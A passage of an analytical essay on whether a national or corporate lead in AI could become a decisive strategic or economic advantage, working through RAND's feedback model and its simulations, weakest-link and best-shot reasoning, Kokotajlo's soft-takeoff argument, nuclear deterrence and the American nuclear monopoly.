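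This seems to contradict Barak and Edelman, but both can be right, depending on how predictable each step is. Suppose that a plan works only if the planner predicts every response correctly:

| Chance of predicting each response | Eight-step plan works | Twenty-step plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% makes a twenty-step plan about three times as likely to work. If the 10% error rate is due to pure chance, however, no model can reduce it, and long plans will usually fail whoever makes them. An opponent can also make each step less predictable, or keep enough money, weapons and supplies in reserve to survive a trap it didn't foresee.

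In real politics, players can also change the game. When China restricted rare earths, the United States took a stake in a mine and guaranteed its prices. A state can bring in an ally, break off talks, or pass a law that makes a rival's move illegal. The game Diplomacy allows alliances, but a player can't add an eighth country or decide to trade with the others instead of fighting. Payne's models could back down, but only by choosing an option the designer had provided. Prompt injection comes closest to changing the game, but it works against software, not governments. Pruet and colleagues still consider it an open question what would enable AI to surpass people in strategy and negotiation.

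Barak and Edelman's two firms would make a better test, because real companies can find new products, partners and markets that no designer thought of. But chance would make the results hard to interpret. If the firm with the better strategist won 55% of the time, it would take about 400 pairs of firms to reliably distinguish this from luck, and each contest might last ten years.

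## RAND's model of when an economic lead grows and when it fades

A country with better AI may use it more widely, earn more and buy more computers, which could improve its AI further. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models this loop in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). The title refers to a condition in which an economic lead feeds itself and the follower can't restore the balance in time for it to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which depends on how far ahead the leader is, Sytsma's term depends on whether the lead is growing, so a small lead can qualify and a large but shrinking one does not.

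### How each gap feeds the others

The model compares a leader and a follower in three respects. Technology quality (*x*) is how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI system does the work. Deployment (*z*) is how much AI adds to the labour of an economy's people. Hardware (*h*) is the capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.

A gap, written Δ, is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that they are level, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

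Δ*y* = *α*Δ*κ* + (1 − *α*)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*)

where *κ* stands for other capital per person, such as buildings and machines, and *α* is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Better technology and wider deployment raise income directly. They also make investment more profitable, so capital follows. If the gaps in technology and deployment are both 0.2, the leader's income is 32% higher before capital responds and 49% higher afterwards, provided that capital costs the same in both economies.

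Once any initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

- **Technology:** change in Δ*x* = −*c*₁Δ*x* + *β* × (the smaller of Δ*z* and Δ*h*)
- **Deployment:** change in Δ*z* = −*c*₂Δ*z* + *ρ*Δ*x* − *τ* × (any excess of Δ*z* over Δ*h*)
- **Hardware:** change in Δ*h* = −*c*₃Δ*h* + *μ*Δ*y*

The three *c*'s are closing rates, which measure how fast each gap would shrink if nothing added to it. (Sytsma writes them as negative numbers, with the letter λ.) At a rate of 0.15, a gap shrinks by half in just under five years.

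The other letters measure how the gaps affect each other. *β* is how much developers learn from having their systems in use, *ρ* is how much extra deployment better technology attracts, and *μ* is how strongly higher income increases hardware. *τ* is how strongly deployment slows when it gets ahead of hardware. The technology equation uses the smaller of two gaps because developers learn only from systems that run.

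### When technology spreads and the lead still grows

Suppose that hardware is plentiful. Each unit of technology gap attracts *ρ* units of deployment a year, while the deployment gap closes at the rate *c*₂, so it settles at roughly *ρ*/*c*₂ times the technology gap. Learning from that deployment adds *βρ*/*c*₂ to each unit of technology gap, and the spread of technology to the follower removes *c*₁. The lead grows if the addition is larger, which means that

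*βρ* > *c*₁*c*₂

With closing rates of 0.15 for technology and 0.20 for deployment, the threshold is 0.03. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows, even though the follower keeps copying the leader's technology. If *β* is 0.1 and *ρ* stays at 0.2, the product is 0.02 and the lead fades.

Growing and fading leads diverge slowly. If the technology and deployment gaps both start at 0.2 and capital adjusts at once, the leader's income starts 49% higher. Twenty years later, it is 97% higher if the lead is growing and 24% higher if it is fading. The growing lead would take more than 90 years to reach a hundredfold gap, and a follower could do a lot in that time. An economy's distance above the threshold matters as much as whether it has crossed it.

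If better AI speeds up AI research enough, the technology gap can also widen by itself. The closing rate *c*₁ is then negative, and so is the threshold. When hardware is plentiful, the lead then grows even if developers learn very little from deployment.

### Why a hardware shortage can protect the leader

A hardware shortage limits how much the leader can deploy, but it also stops a follower from using technology it has copied. If the richer side can add hardware faster, the shortage holds the follower back.

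When hardware limits deployment, the lead grows if

*βμ* > *c*₁(*c*₃ − *μ*)

*ρ* no longer appears because demand for better AI can't increase deployment when there are no machines to run it. For example, with closing rates of 0.15 for technology and 0.20 for hardware, and *β* at 0.2, the lead grows if *μ* is 0.1, since the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.015. If *μ* is 0.05, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.0225, so the lead fades.

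The switch comes at a *μ* of about 0.086. Sytsma relates *μ* values of 0.003–0.1 to annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3–10% of national output. The lower end is close to worldwide cloud spending in 2025, and the upper end represents wartime mobilisation. On that reading, the leader in this example would need to spend at close to wartime levels. If learning from deployment were much stronger, with a *β* of 1, a *μ* of 0.026 would be enough.

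Slow investment in other capital delays the growth of the income gap, but it can't make a growing lead fade when hardware is plentiful.

### How often the lead reached a hundredfold

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. They varied the length of the leader's head start and the speed at which capital adjusts, and drew the other numbers at random from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
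|---|---|---|
| Closing rate for technology, *c*₁ | −0.50 to 0.30 | How fast research goes out of date, and estimates of faster software progress |
| Closing rate for deployment, *c*₂ | 0.09 to 0.36 | The spread of smartphones |
| Closing rate for hardware, *c*₃ | 0.10 to 0.37 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from deployment, *β* | 0 to 1 | None |
| Deployment drawn by technology, *ρ* | 0 to 1 | None |

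Depending on the settings, between 39% and 62% of the model's runs reached a hundredfold income gap. To open that gap from equality in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the two populations were equal and the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire output.

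| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays under 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes the final gap larger but hardly changes how often the lead fades. At the top of the range, two years of outside advantage make the leader about seven times as strong in each of technology, deployment and hardware before any feedback.

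Sytsma counts the middle group of runs as decisive economic advantages because the lead is growing, but after 20 years the leader's income is on average only about 30% higher. A follower that close behind has plenty of ways to respond, so many of these runs don't obviously meet the definition.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a technology gap that widened by itself. In another 80, the leader reached that gap by reinvesting its income in scarce hardware. Only two relied on learning from deployment alone. When such learning drove the gap, hardware usually became scarce as deployment grew, and reinvestment then became the main driver.

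These totals depend heavily on the range for *c*₁. Five-eighths of that range is negative, so in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs Sytsma assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. For someone who expects technology to keep spreading, as it has in the past, 5% is therefore a better starting estimate than 50%.

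The negative end of the range depends on a series of guesses. Sytsma began with an estimate that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, then assumed that half of that progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be −0.21 instead of −0.50.

### Early and late intervention

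Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing power and slows its construction of new hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits where people adopt the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how many of the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap stayed below it under each policy:

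| Policy | Technology gap widens by itself | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial does badly in the first column partly because of the policy sizes Sytsma chose. Even the strong version raises *c*₁ by only 0.06, which has little effect when *c*₁ is −0.3. The percentages in the second column come from about 80 runs.

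In a shorter article for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma concludes that weak early action works better than strong late action. The case for acting early is clearest in the runs where advances in technology speed up further advances. In those runs, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time at the earliest starting points, and that rate fell quickly as the gap grew. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points, and it worked much better than weak denial even at a fivefold gap.

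A follower also needs the means to carry out such a policy. A much poorer follower would need its own chokepoint, as China has with magnets.

### Two numbers nobody has measured

Sytsma acknowledges that there is no precedent from which to measure *β* and *ρ*, but the ranges chosen for them are still strong assumptions. If *β* were 1, a leader with twice the follower's labour, counting people and AI together, would double its relative productivity in a year through learning from use alone. At the middle of the range, 0.5, it would gain about 40% a year. Productivity in rich countries normally grows by 1% or 2% a year.

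With these ranges, about six in seven runs in which the technology gap closes by itself would still pass the first threshold if hardware were plentiful, so the simulations don't show that such a loop is likely.

Companies learn from deployment. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company retrains its coding model on billions of tokens from users' sessions and can produce a new version every five hours. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar loop for conversational characters that draws on millions of real interactions. That system is meant to make conversations more engaging, which may not raise an economy's productivity. Both cases suggest that *β* is above zero, but a rival with its own users is learning too, and neither case shows how large the advantage is.

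There is some reason to think *ρ* is small. In an interview with Sweet (2026) for *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman points out that people can easily switch from one chatbot to another, whereas a social network ties its users to the service their friends use. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find, using their own economic model, that a developer has more trouble keeping a business customer that can take its accumulated experience to a competing AI model. But businesses may build up more of this experience than people who chat, so switching could get harder.

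Furman also compares AI models to cars that can already go much faster than most drivers need. The best models would still matter in cybersecurity and some research, but most users could manage with less. RAND's model can't represent this saturation because it has only one good and constant rates. In the earlier example, if better AI stopped attracting new deployment in half of its uses and *ρ* fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the product would drop to 0.02 and the lead would begin to fade.

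### If people are still needed

The main model assumes that AI can replace people in every task. An appendix relaxes this with an elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour. The effect of deployment then depends on how much 1% more AI labour adds to total effective labour:

| AI labour relative to human labour | AI fully replaces people | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
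| Equal | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10 times | 0.91% | 0.76% | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.01% |

Sytsma concludes that the need for people weakens the feedback while AI is scarce, and that this weakening disappears as AI spreads. That is right when the elasticity is above 1, but below 1 the weakening grows as AI spreads, because human labour becomes the bottleneck. Sytsma doesn't work through that case in the appendix.

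Suppose the strength of the loop, 0.04 in the growing example, is scaled by the number in the table, so that 1% gives the full 0.04. The number in the table then has to stay above 0.75% for the loop to pass the threshold of 0.03. At an elasticity of 2, the lead fades until AI labour is nine times human labour, and grows after that. At 0.5, it can grow only while AI labour is less than a third of human labour. An economy's lead could therefore switch between growing and fading without any change in policy.

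### Copying, trade and missing goods

The model also keeps the closing rates constant, although a follower might copy faster when there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that if the closing rate rose enough as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

Copying might speed up along with invention. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that if one country's AI makes progress a hundred times faster, engineers elsewhere will still take months to work out how its products function. Tom Davidson replied that if both sides have good AI, copying should speed up about as much as inventing.

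In the fading example, the product is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.03. If AI doubles *β* and *ρ* but leaves the closing rates alone, the product rises to 0.08 and the lead grows. If AI doubles the closing rates as well, the threshold rises to 0.12 and the lead fades faster than before. Kokotajlo's view is more convincing if the follower has no comparable AI. If the follower is six months behind, the strength of that view depends on how much AI improves in those six months.

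Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers what a model of two separate economies leaves out. If the United States kept a quarter of world output, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so a country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. No country makes everything it needs, so Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leader might accept that if growth were fast enough.

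Davidson finds the spread of technology a stronger objection. American companies would want to sell AI services to German factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and many of the new machines would then be built in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from getting its technology. In Sytsma's terms, that effort would have to lower the closing rates, and it would cause the leader's own companies to lose sales.

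### A lead in hardware or deployment alone

Under these equations, a lead in hardware alone fades. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's hardware but the same technology and deployment. The smaller of Δ*z* and Δ*h* is then zero, so the leader learns nothing extra. Its income is no higher either, so it has no extra money to maintain the hardware lead. At a closing rate of 0.20, half of that lead is gone in three and a half years.

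This result reflects the model's design more than the real effect of chips. A country short of chips deploys less AI than it wants to, which would open a deployment gap. Sytsma's equations slow a leader whose deployment outruns its hardware, but they include no corresponding penalty for a follower that lacks hardware. They therefore can't represent the most direct effect of American export controls on China.

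A lead in deployment alone also has no effect if the leader and follower have equal hardware, because the extra systems have nothing to run on. But with plentiful hardware, *β* and *ρ* at 0.2 and the earlier closing rates, a leader with a deployment gap of 0.4 and no initial lead in technology would have technology about 40% better than the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma suggests in the shorter article that winning the races for deployment and infrastructure may be enough, and the equations support this if the leader wins both and learning is strong. Of the three leads, only a lead in technology can start the process alone, because it attracts deployment and raises income.

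The model has only one good, so it can't show whether a lead in one good gives power over a rival. It leaves out, for example, a follower withholding magnets or a leader deciding whether to sell the follower chips. The model also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners intend.

A hundredfold income gap also doesn't mean that the leader can tell others what to do. Sytsma leaves open how economic dominance would turn into military or political power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, argues that a country with human-level AI would still have to find uses for it that are worth their cost, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

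## What the cases share and whether one lead is enough

Seven domains, from correspondence chess to chipmaking, show how differently a lead can turn out:

| Domain | Cause of the ceiling | Catch-up time | Did the leader convert its lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence chess | Best play almost certainly leads to a draw | Minutes, since anyone can download the best engine | No |
| Language-model tests | The maximum score | A few weeks to nine months | Partly, into hacking |
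| Mathematics | None known for the subject as a whole | About ten days to three weeks | No, because the finders published |
| Codebreaking and hacking | None known, except where a proof rules out a flaw | Four months to sixteen years | Yes, in war, while the secret lasted |
| AI research | None known, though computing power may limit the pace | About six to eight months, judging by the models | So far mostly into faster AI research |
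| Chipmaking | Physics, for each type of machine | More than a decade, and China is still behind | Into computing power, but not into a comparable lead in models |
| Forecasting and strategy | Chance, at a disputed level | About a year for AI to draw level with expert forecasters | Briefly, into trading profits |

The catch-up times are only roughly comparable, because the forecasting figure compares AI with people while the others compare rivals. The figures for language models are also estimates, and they differ. In a 2026 essay for CFIR, a Greek council on international relations, Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias put the American lead in AI at roughly six months.

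A domain can be far from its ceiling and still offer no lasting lead. Mathematics has no known ceiling, yet Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the same famous hypothesis about ten days apart. A lead can also last in a domain near its ceiling, as in chess, where engines play almost perfectly but Stockfish has won the engine championship twelve seasons in a row.

A high ceiling on performance leaves room for a lead, but how long the lead lasts depends on what a follower needs to catch up. A chess player needs a copy of a chess engine file. A laboratory that wants to match a proof needs a strong enough model and a few days or weeks of computing. A chipmaker that wants to replace ASML needs mirrors that only one company can make and engineers with years of practice.

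Turning a lead into an advantage depended on excluding rivals. Britain's wartime codebreakers did this through secrecy and the United States through export controls. OpenAI gave up any power to exclude rivals when it published its theorems.

### Weakest links and best shots

The value of a single lead also depends on how domains combine. In production, when inputs are hard to substitute for one another, the scarcest one limits total output, so a lead in any other adds little. This need not hold in conflict.

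Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways in which separate efforts can combine into a public good, meaning something that a whole community shares. Economists had usually added the efforts up. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort sets the total, as when several landowners each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough. With efforts of 9, 5 and 2, the rules give these totals:

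| Rule | Total | Largest effort doubled | Smallest effort doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 25 | 18 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best shot | 9 | 18 | 9 |

The same rules apply across the domains where a country competes. A lead in its strongest domain adds nothing under the weakest-link rule but a great deal under the best-shot rule.

Hirshleifer was mainly interested in people's tendency to contribute too little to a public good. He showed that this problem is much milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Export controls on chipmaking machines follow the weakest-link rule, because one willing supplier can defeat them. Each government has a reason to comply because it knows its own lapse would undo the others' work, but ASML still loses the sales.

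A defender often has to succeed everywhere, because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a country has 20 independent defences, such as the networks of its banks, ministries and power companies, and each withstands an attack with probability 0.95. All 20 hold only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so an attacker who tries them all gets in somewhere 64% of the time. For all 20 to hold 95% of the time, the defender would have to cut each failure rate from 5% to about 0.26%.

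One lead helps the defender very little here. Making a single defence perfect raises the chance that all 20 hold from 36% to 38%, but an attacker who can break one of them nine times in ten lowers that chance to 4%.

In that example, the probabilities are fixed. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, let both sides choose how much effort to spend on each front, and the defender does even worse. With many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on every front. Each additional front takes more effort to defend without adding to the value of what the defender keeps. Defenders in their model sometimes surrender without a fight.

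Real defences aren't independent. If all 20 networks run the same software, they tend to hold or fail together, so breaches are rarer but more damaging. Even one breach can be serious, as in Jones's examples of an attacker using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Still, hacking a bank doesn't give the attacker control of the country. To dominate a nuclear-armed state, the attacker has to prevent retaliation, and here it is the attacker who can't fail even once. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what a disarming strike requires. The attacker must stop the defender from launching on warning, find and sink its submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos and intercept any missiles that survive. It must also overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

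If the five military tasks were independent and the attacker had a 50% chance at each, its chance of completing all five would be 3%. Perfecting one task would raise that only to 6%, while a 90% chance at each would raise it to 59%. Missile defence can partly make up for failures in the other tasks, but the margin is very small. If a strike destroyed 990 of 1,000 warheads and interceptors had a 90% chance of stopping each of the remaining ten, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one got through.

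### The case that one lead is enough

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progressed gradually and many projects took part. He imagined a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and a company can keep secrets for a year or two more easily than a whole economy can for decades.

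Within months, Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas, a mistake he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose a company has private ideas that would take everyone else three years to find at today's pace. If the whole world starts innovating ten times faster, everyone else will find them in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need ten times as many private ideas. That is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

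The mistake matters most when the leader gets most of its ideas from public research, which speeds up its rivals too. If every project relied only on its own discoveries, the lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo still thought a company that started with about 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably gain a decisive advantage. Closed laboratories whose AI does a growing share of their research fit his original assumption better than companies did in 2019.

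He made a bolder claim in 2025, in the comments on Forethought's essay about one country outgrowing the rest. If progress were 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary military progress. Leaks would also become rarer, because no human employee would know the important secrets. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world this way if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

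The growth would have to be extraordinarily fast. If the leader starts with a quarter of the world's machines and factories and everyone else's stock stays the same, it must triple its own to hold half the total within six months. That means doubling about every four months. A country that starts with 5% would have to double its stock about every six weeks. Davidson replied that it is hard to know whether machines and factories could double in less than three months so soon after such a leap in AI.

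Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, reaches a similar conclusion about military power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. A country that falls behind in an ordinary weapon, such as a hypersonic missile, can make up for it with other strengths, but he argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give the leader a decisive military advantage.

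A reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" decisive advantage, which is a lead across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, which is an overwhelming lead in a single capability. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both describe a lead in AI that becomes broad, and neither shows that a lead in only one domain would be decisive.

Pimpale describes how a lead in AI might threaten a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attackers have had the advantage over missile defences because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops, for example $10 million against $1 million. Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as satellites that look for the wakes of submarines, and underwater drones that follow the submarines.

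These figures are less favourable to the leader than they look. A tenfold saving would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. In Pimpale's example of a successful defence, interceptors cost $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and office costs made up between 49% and 69% of spending. If AI did all that work at no cost and other costs stayed the same, the total would fall only two- to threefold. Pimpale expects further savings on components and on the engineering work within manufacturing, but even a tenfold cut would require AI to remove most of those costs too.

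### Imitation, factories and retaliation

A six-month lead may be long enough for hacking but is short for building weapons, because digital and physical power "operate on different clocks", as Levite and Platias put it. The country with more factories can therefore win even if it gets the design later. Suppose the leader gets a new drone design six months before its rival and can make 100 drones a year, while the rival can make 300. Nine months after the leader starts production, each side has 75 drones, and from then on the rival has more. China has vast production capacity and a protected home market, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* concludes that only a coalition could match China's scale.

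A leader in AI would also depend on suppliers that control chokepoints. China mines almost 70% of the world's rare earths and refines most of them, according to *The Coming Battle for AI* (Wordsworth, 2025). Friendly companies could use their leverage too. Davidson pointed out in his exchange with Kokotajlo that ASML could demand a large share of the leading AI company's profits, or wait six months and deal with its rival instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or hire its suppliers and build its own machines within six months.

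The leader would have to work 26 times faster to fit ASML's thirteen years of development into six months. Wafers take so long to make that the leader would have time for only two rounds of trial and error. Davidson's view is more convincing here unless AI can get almost everything right the first time.

The follower can also act before it loses the ability to retaliate, by building more silos and submarines or sabotaging the leader's training runs. Mateusz warns that China might even attack first if it expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage soon. So the leader faces some of the danger even if its lead would never have been decisive, because the follower acts on what it expects.

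The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 16, 1945 to August 29, 1949, the dates given in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Despite this large lead, the United States had a small arsenal. The book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* counts 9 American warheads in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, while American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry the bombs, and that year crews could prepare only two bombs a day, so readying all 50 would have taken 25 days. American planners expected the Red Army to overrun most of Western Europe within months if war broke out. The monopoly did make Stalin cautious. When he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, he left the air routes open, and he eventually lifted the blockade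 rather than fight. But the United States could not dictate Soviet policy, and Stalin's crash programme produced a bomb in half the time that American intelligence had predicted, according to Houghton.

The monopoly is a good guide to how long it can take to turn an invention into military power. If the Soviet Union had needed the eight years that the prediction implies, the United States would have had more than a thousand warheads by then, and its lead might have been decisive. The comparison is weaker for software, since a company can run a new model in its existing data centres as soon as training ends. AI might also speed up its own deployment, whereas a bomb can't design the bombers that carry it.

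The United States never tried to use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union either, so nobody knows how much it could have achieved. Some Americans called for a preventive war at the time, but a participant in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that killing millions of people without being able to claim self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. A less scrupulous government might have achieved more with the same arsenal.

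### Superintelligence or bounded and jagged intelligence

Governments have to choose a strategy before they know which of these arguments is right. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, offer a way to do this in Foreign Affairs' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They start by asking whether AI will progress towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best models or planning to copy them. Two answers to each of these three questions give eight possible worlds.

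Sullivan and Feldman use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" intelligence. It is bounded because progress runs into limits, at least for a while, and jagged because the same system may be brilliant at mathematics or programming but poor at judgement or some physical tasks. They think even a narrow lead could be decisive in a world with superintelligence. If AI is bounded and jagged, they would put less money into the most ambitious research and more into getting people to use AI.

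Their advice also depends on how easily a rival can catch up. The table combines the worlds in which China races with those in which it doesn't:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Protect models and chips. If China is racing, consider a new Manhattan Project and an agreement on mutual restraint. | Keep up with the best models if others are racing, and build defences against the same technology in other hands. |
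| Bounded and jagged | Fund research and the use of AI, and build up robotics and manufacturing. | Spread American systems abroad, possibly by giving away safe versions. |

If China is not racing and catching up is hard, the United States would have time to slow down and make its systems safer. Export controls help most when catching up is hard and are almost useless if China can make equally good chips itself. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the world they think most likely, prepare for the most dangerous ones and change course as evidence comes in.

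Today's evidence doesn't fit neatly into any of the boxes. AI is clearly jagged, since models have saturated competition mathematics but still fail most research tasks that take hundreds of hours. AI progress doesn't look bounded yet, because METR found AI research speeding up at Anthropic without an obvious bottleneck. Catching up is fairly easy in AI models but hard in chipmaking, so a single industry can belong in both columns.

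Sullivan and Feldman consider the stakes lower if AI is bounded and jagged. That is probably true in general, but the stakes also depend on what the system is good at. AI that could locate every submarine would be extremely dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else.

### Three conditions for a single lead

The ways in which domains combine, and the objections to Kokotajlo's argument, suggest three conditions for one lead to be enough:

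1. The domain is a bottleneck. If the rival has a good substitute, it can do without whatever the leader controls.
2. The leader can convert its lead before the rival catches up.
3. The rival can't retaliate, or withhold something that the leader needs.

The bottleneck can be military as well as economic. For example, every army, navy and bank needs secure communication, so an attacker who breaks a widely used code damages all of them at once.

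| Lead | Is it a bottleneck? | Is conversion faster than catch-up? | Is the rival unable to hit back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret codebreaking | Yes, if the rival relies on the code | Probably, for reading messages | No |
| AI research | Yes, for domains that still reward better AI | In hacking, but probably not in manufacturing | No |
| Western chipmaking machines | Yes | Yes for computing power, not so far for AI models | No, China can withhold magnets |
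| Chinese rare-earth refining | Yes | Yes, for winning concessions | No, the United States can withhold chips and machines |
| American nuclear monopoly | Only in part, since armies in Europe also mattered | No | No, the Red Army could overrun Western Europe |

None of these leads meets the last condition, partly because the rival is, by assumption, level in every other domain. Such a rival has a comparable nuclear arsenal and important supplies of its own, so it can normally hit back. A single lead can be decisive against it only by taking away that ability, directly or through conversion.

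The situation is different when the rival can't hit back, as Japan couldn't in 1945. Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic bomb, but by then it had lost most of its navy, its cities were in ruins and the Soviet Union had declared war on it. The United States was ahead in almost everything, so Japan's surrender doesn't show that one lead is enough.

Two leads come closest to removing a rival's ability to retaliate. One is a lead in codebreaking or hacking, if it lets the attacker disable the rival's nuclear command system. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack launch-on-warning systems outright, but might confuse or delay them. The attacker would also have to be sure the hack would work, and couldn't test it on the real system without risking discovery.

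The other is a lead in AI research, if it produces leads in finding submarines, intercepting missiles and destroying launchers at about the same time. This would take far more than a six-month lead at today's pace, because the leader would have to build and launch thousands of satellites and interceptors. It couldn't hide the launches, so a rival would have years to add warheads, copy the technology or threaten war.

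The leader would therefore need either a very fast physical build-up, as Kokotajlo expects, or a way to slow the follower down. An AI company could use an early lead in hacking to damage a rival's training runs, extending the rival's catch-up time from six months to two years. That would meet the condition on catch-up time but make retaliation more likely, since the rival might treat the sabotage as an attack while its own weapons still worked.
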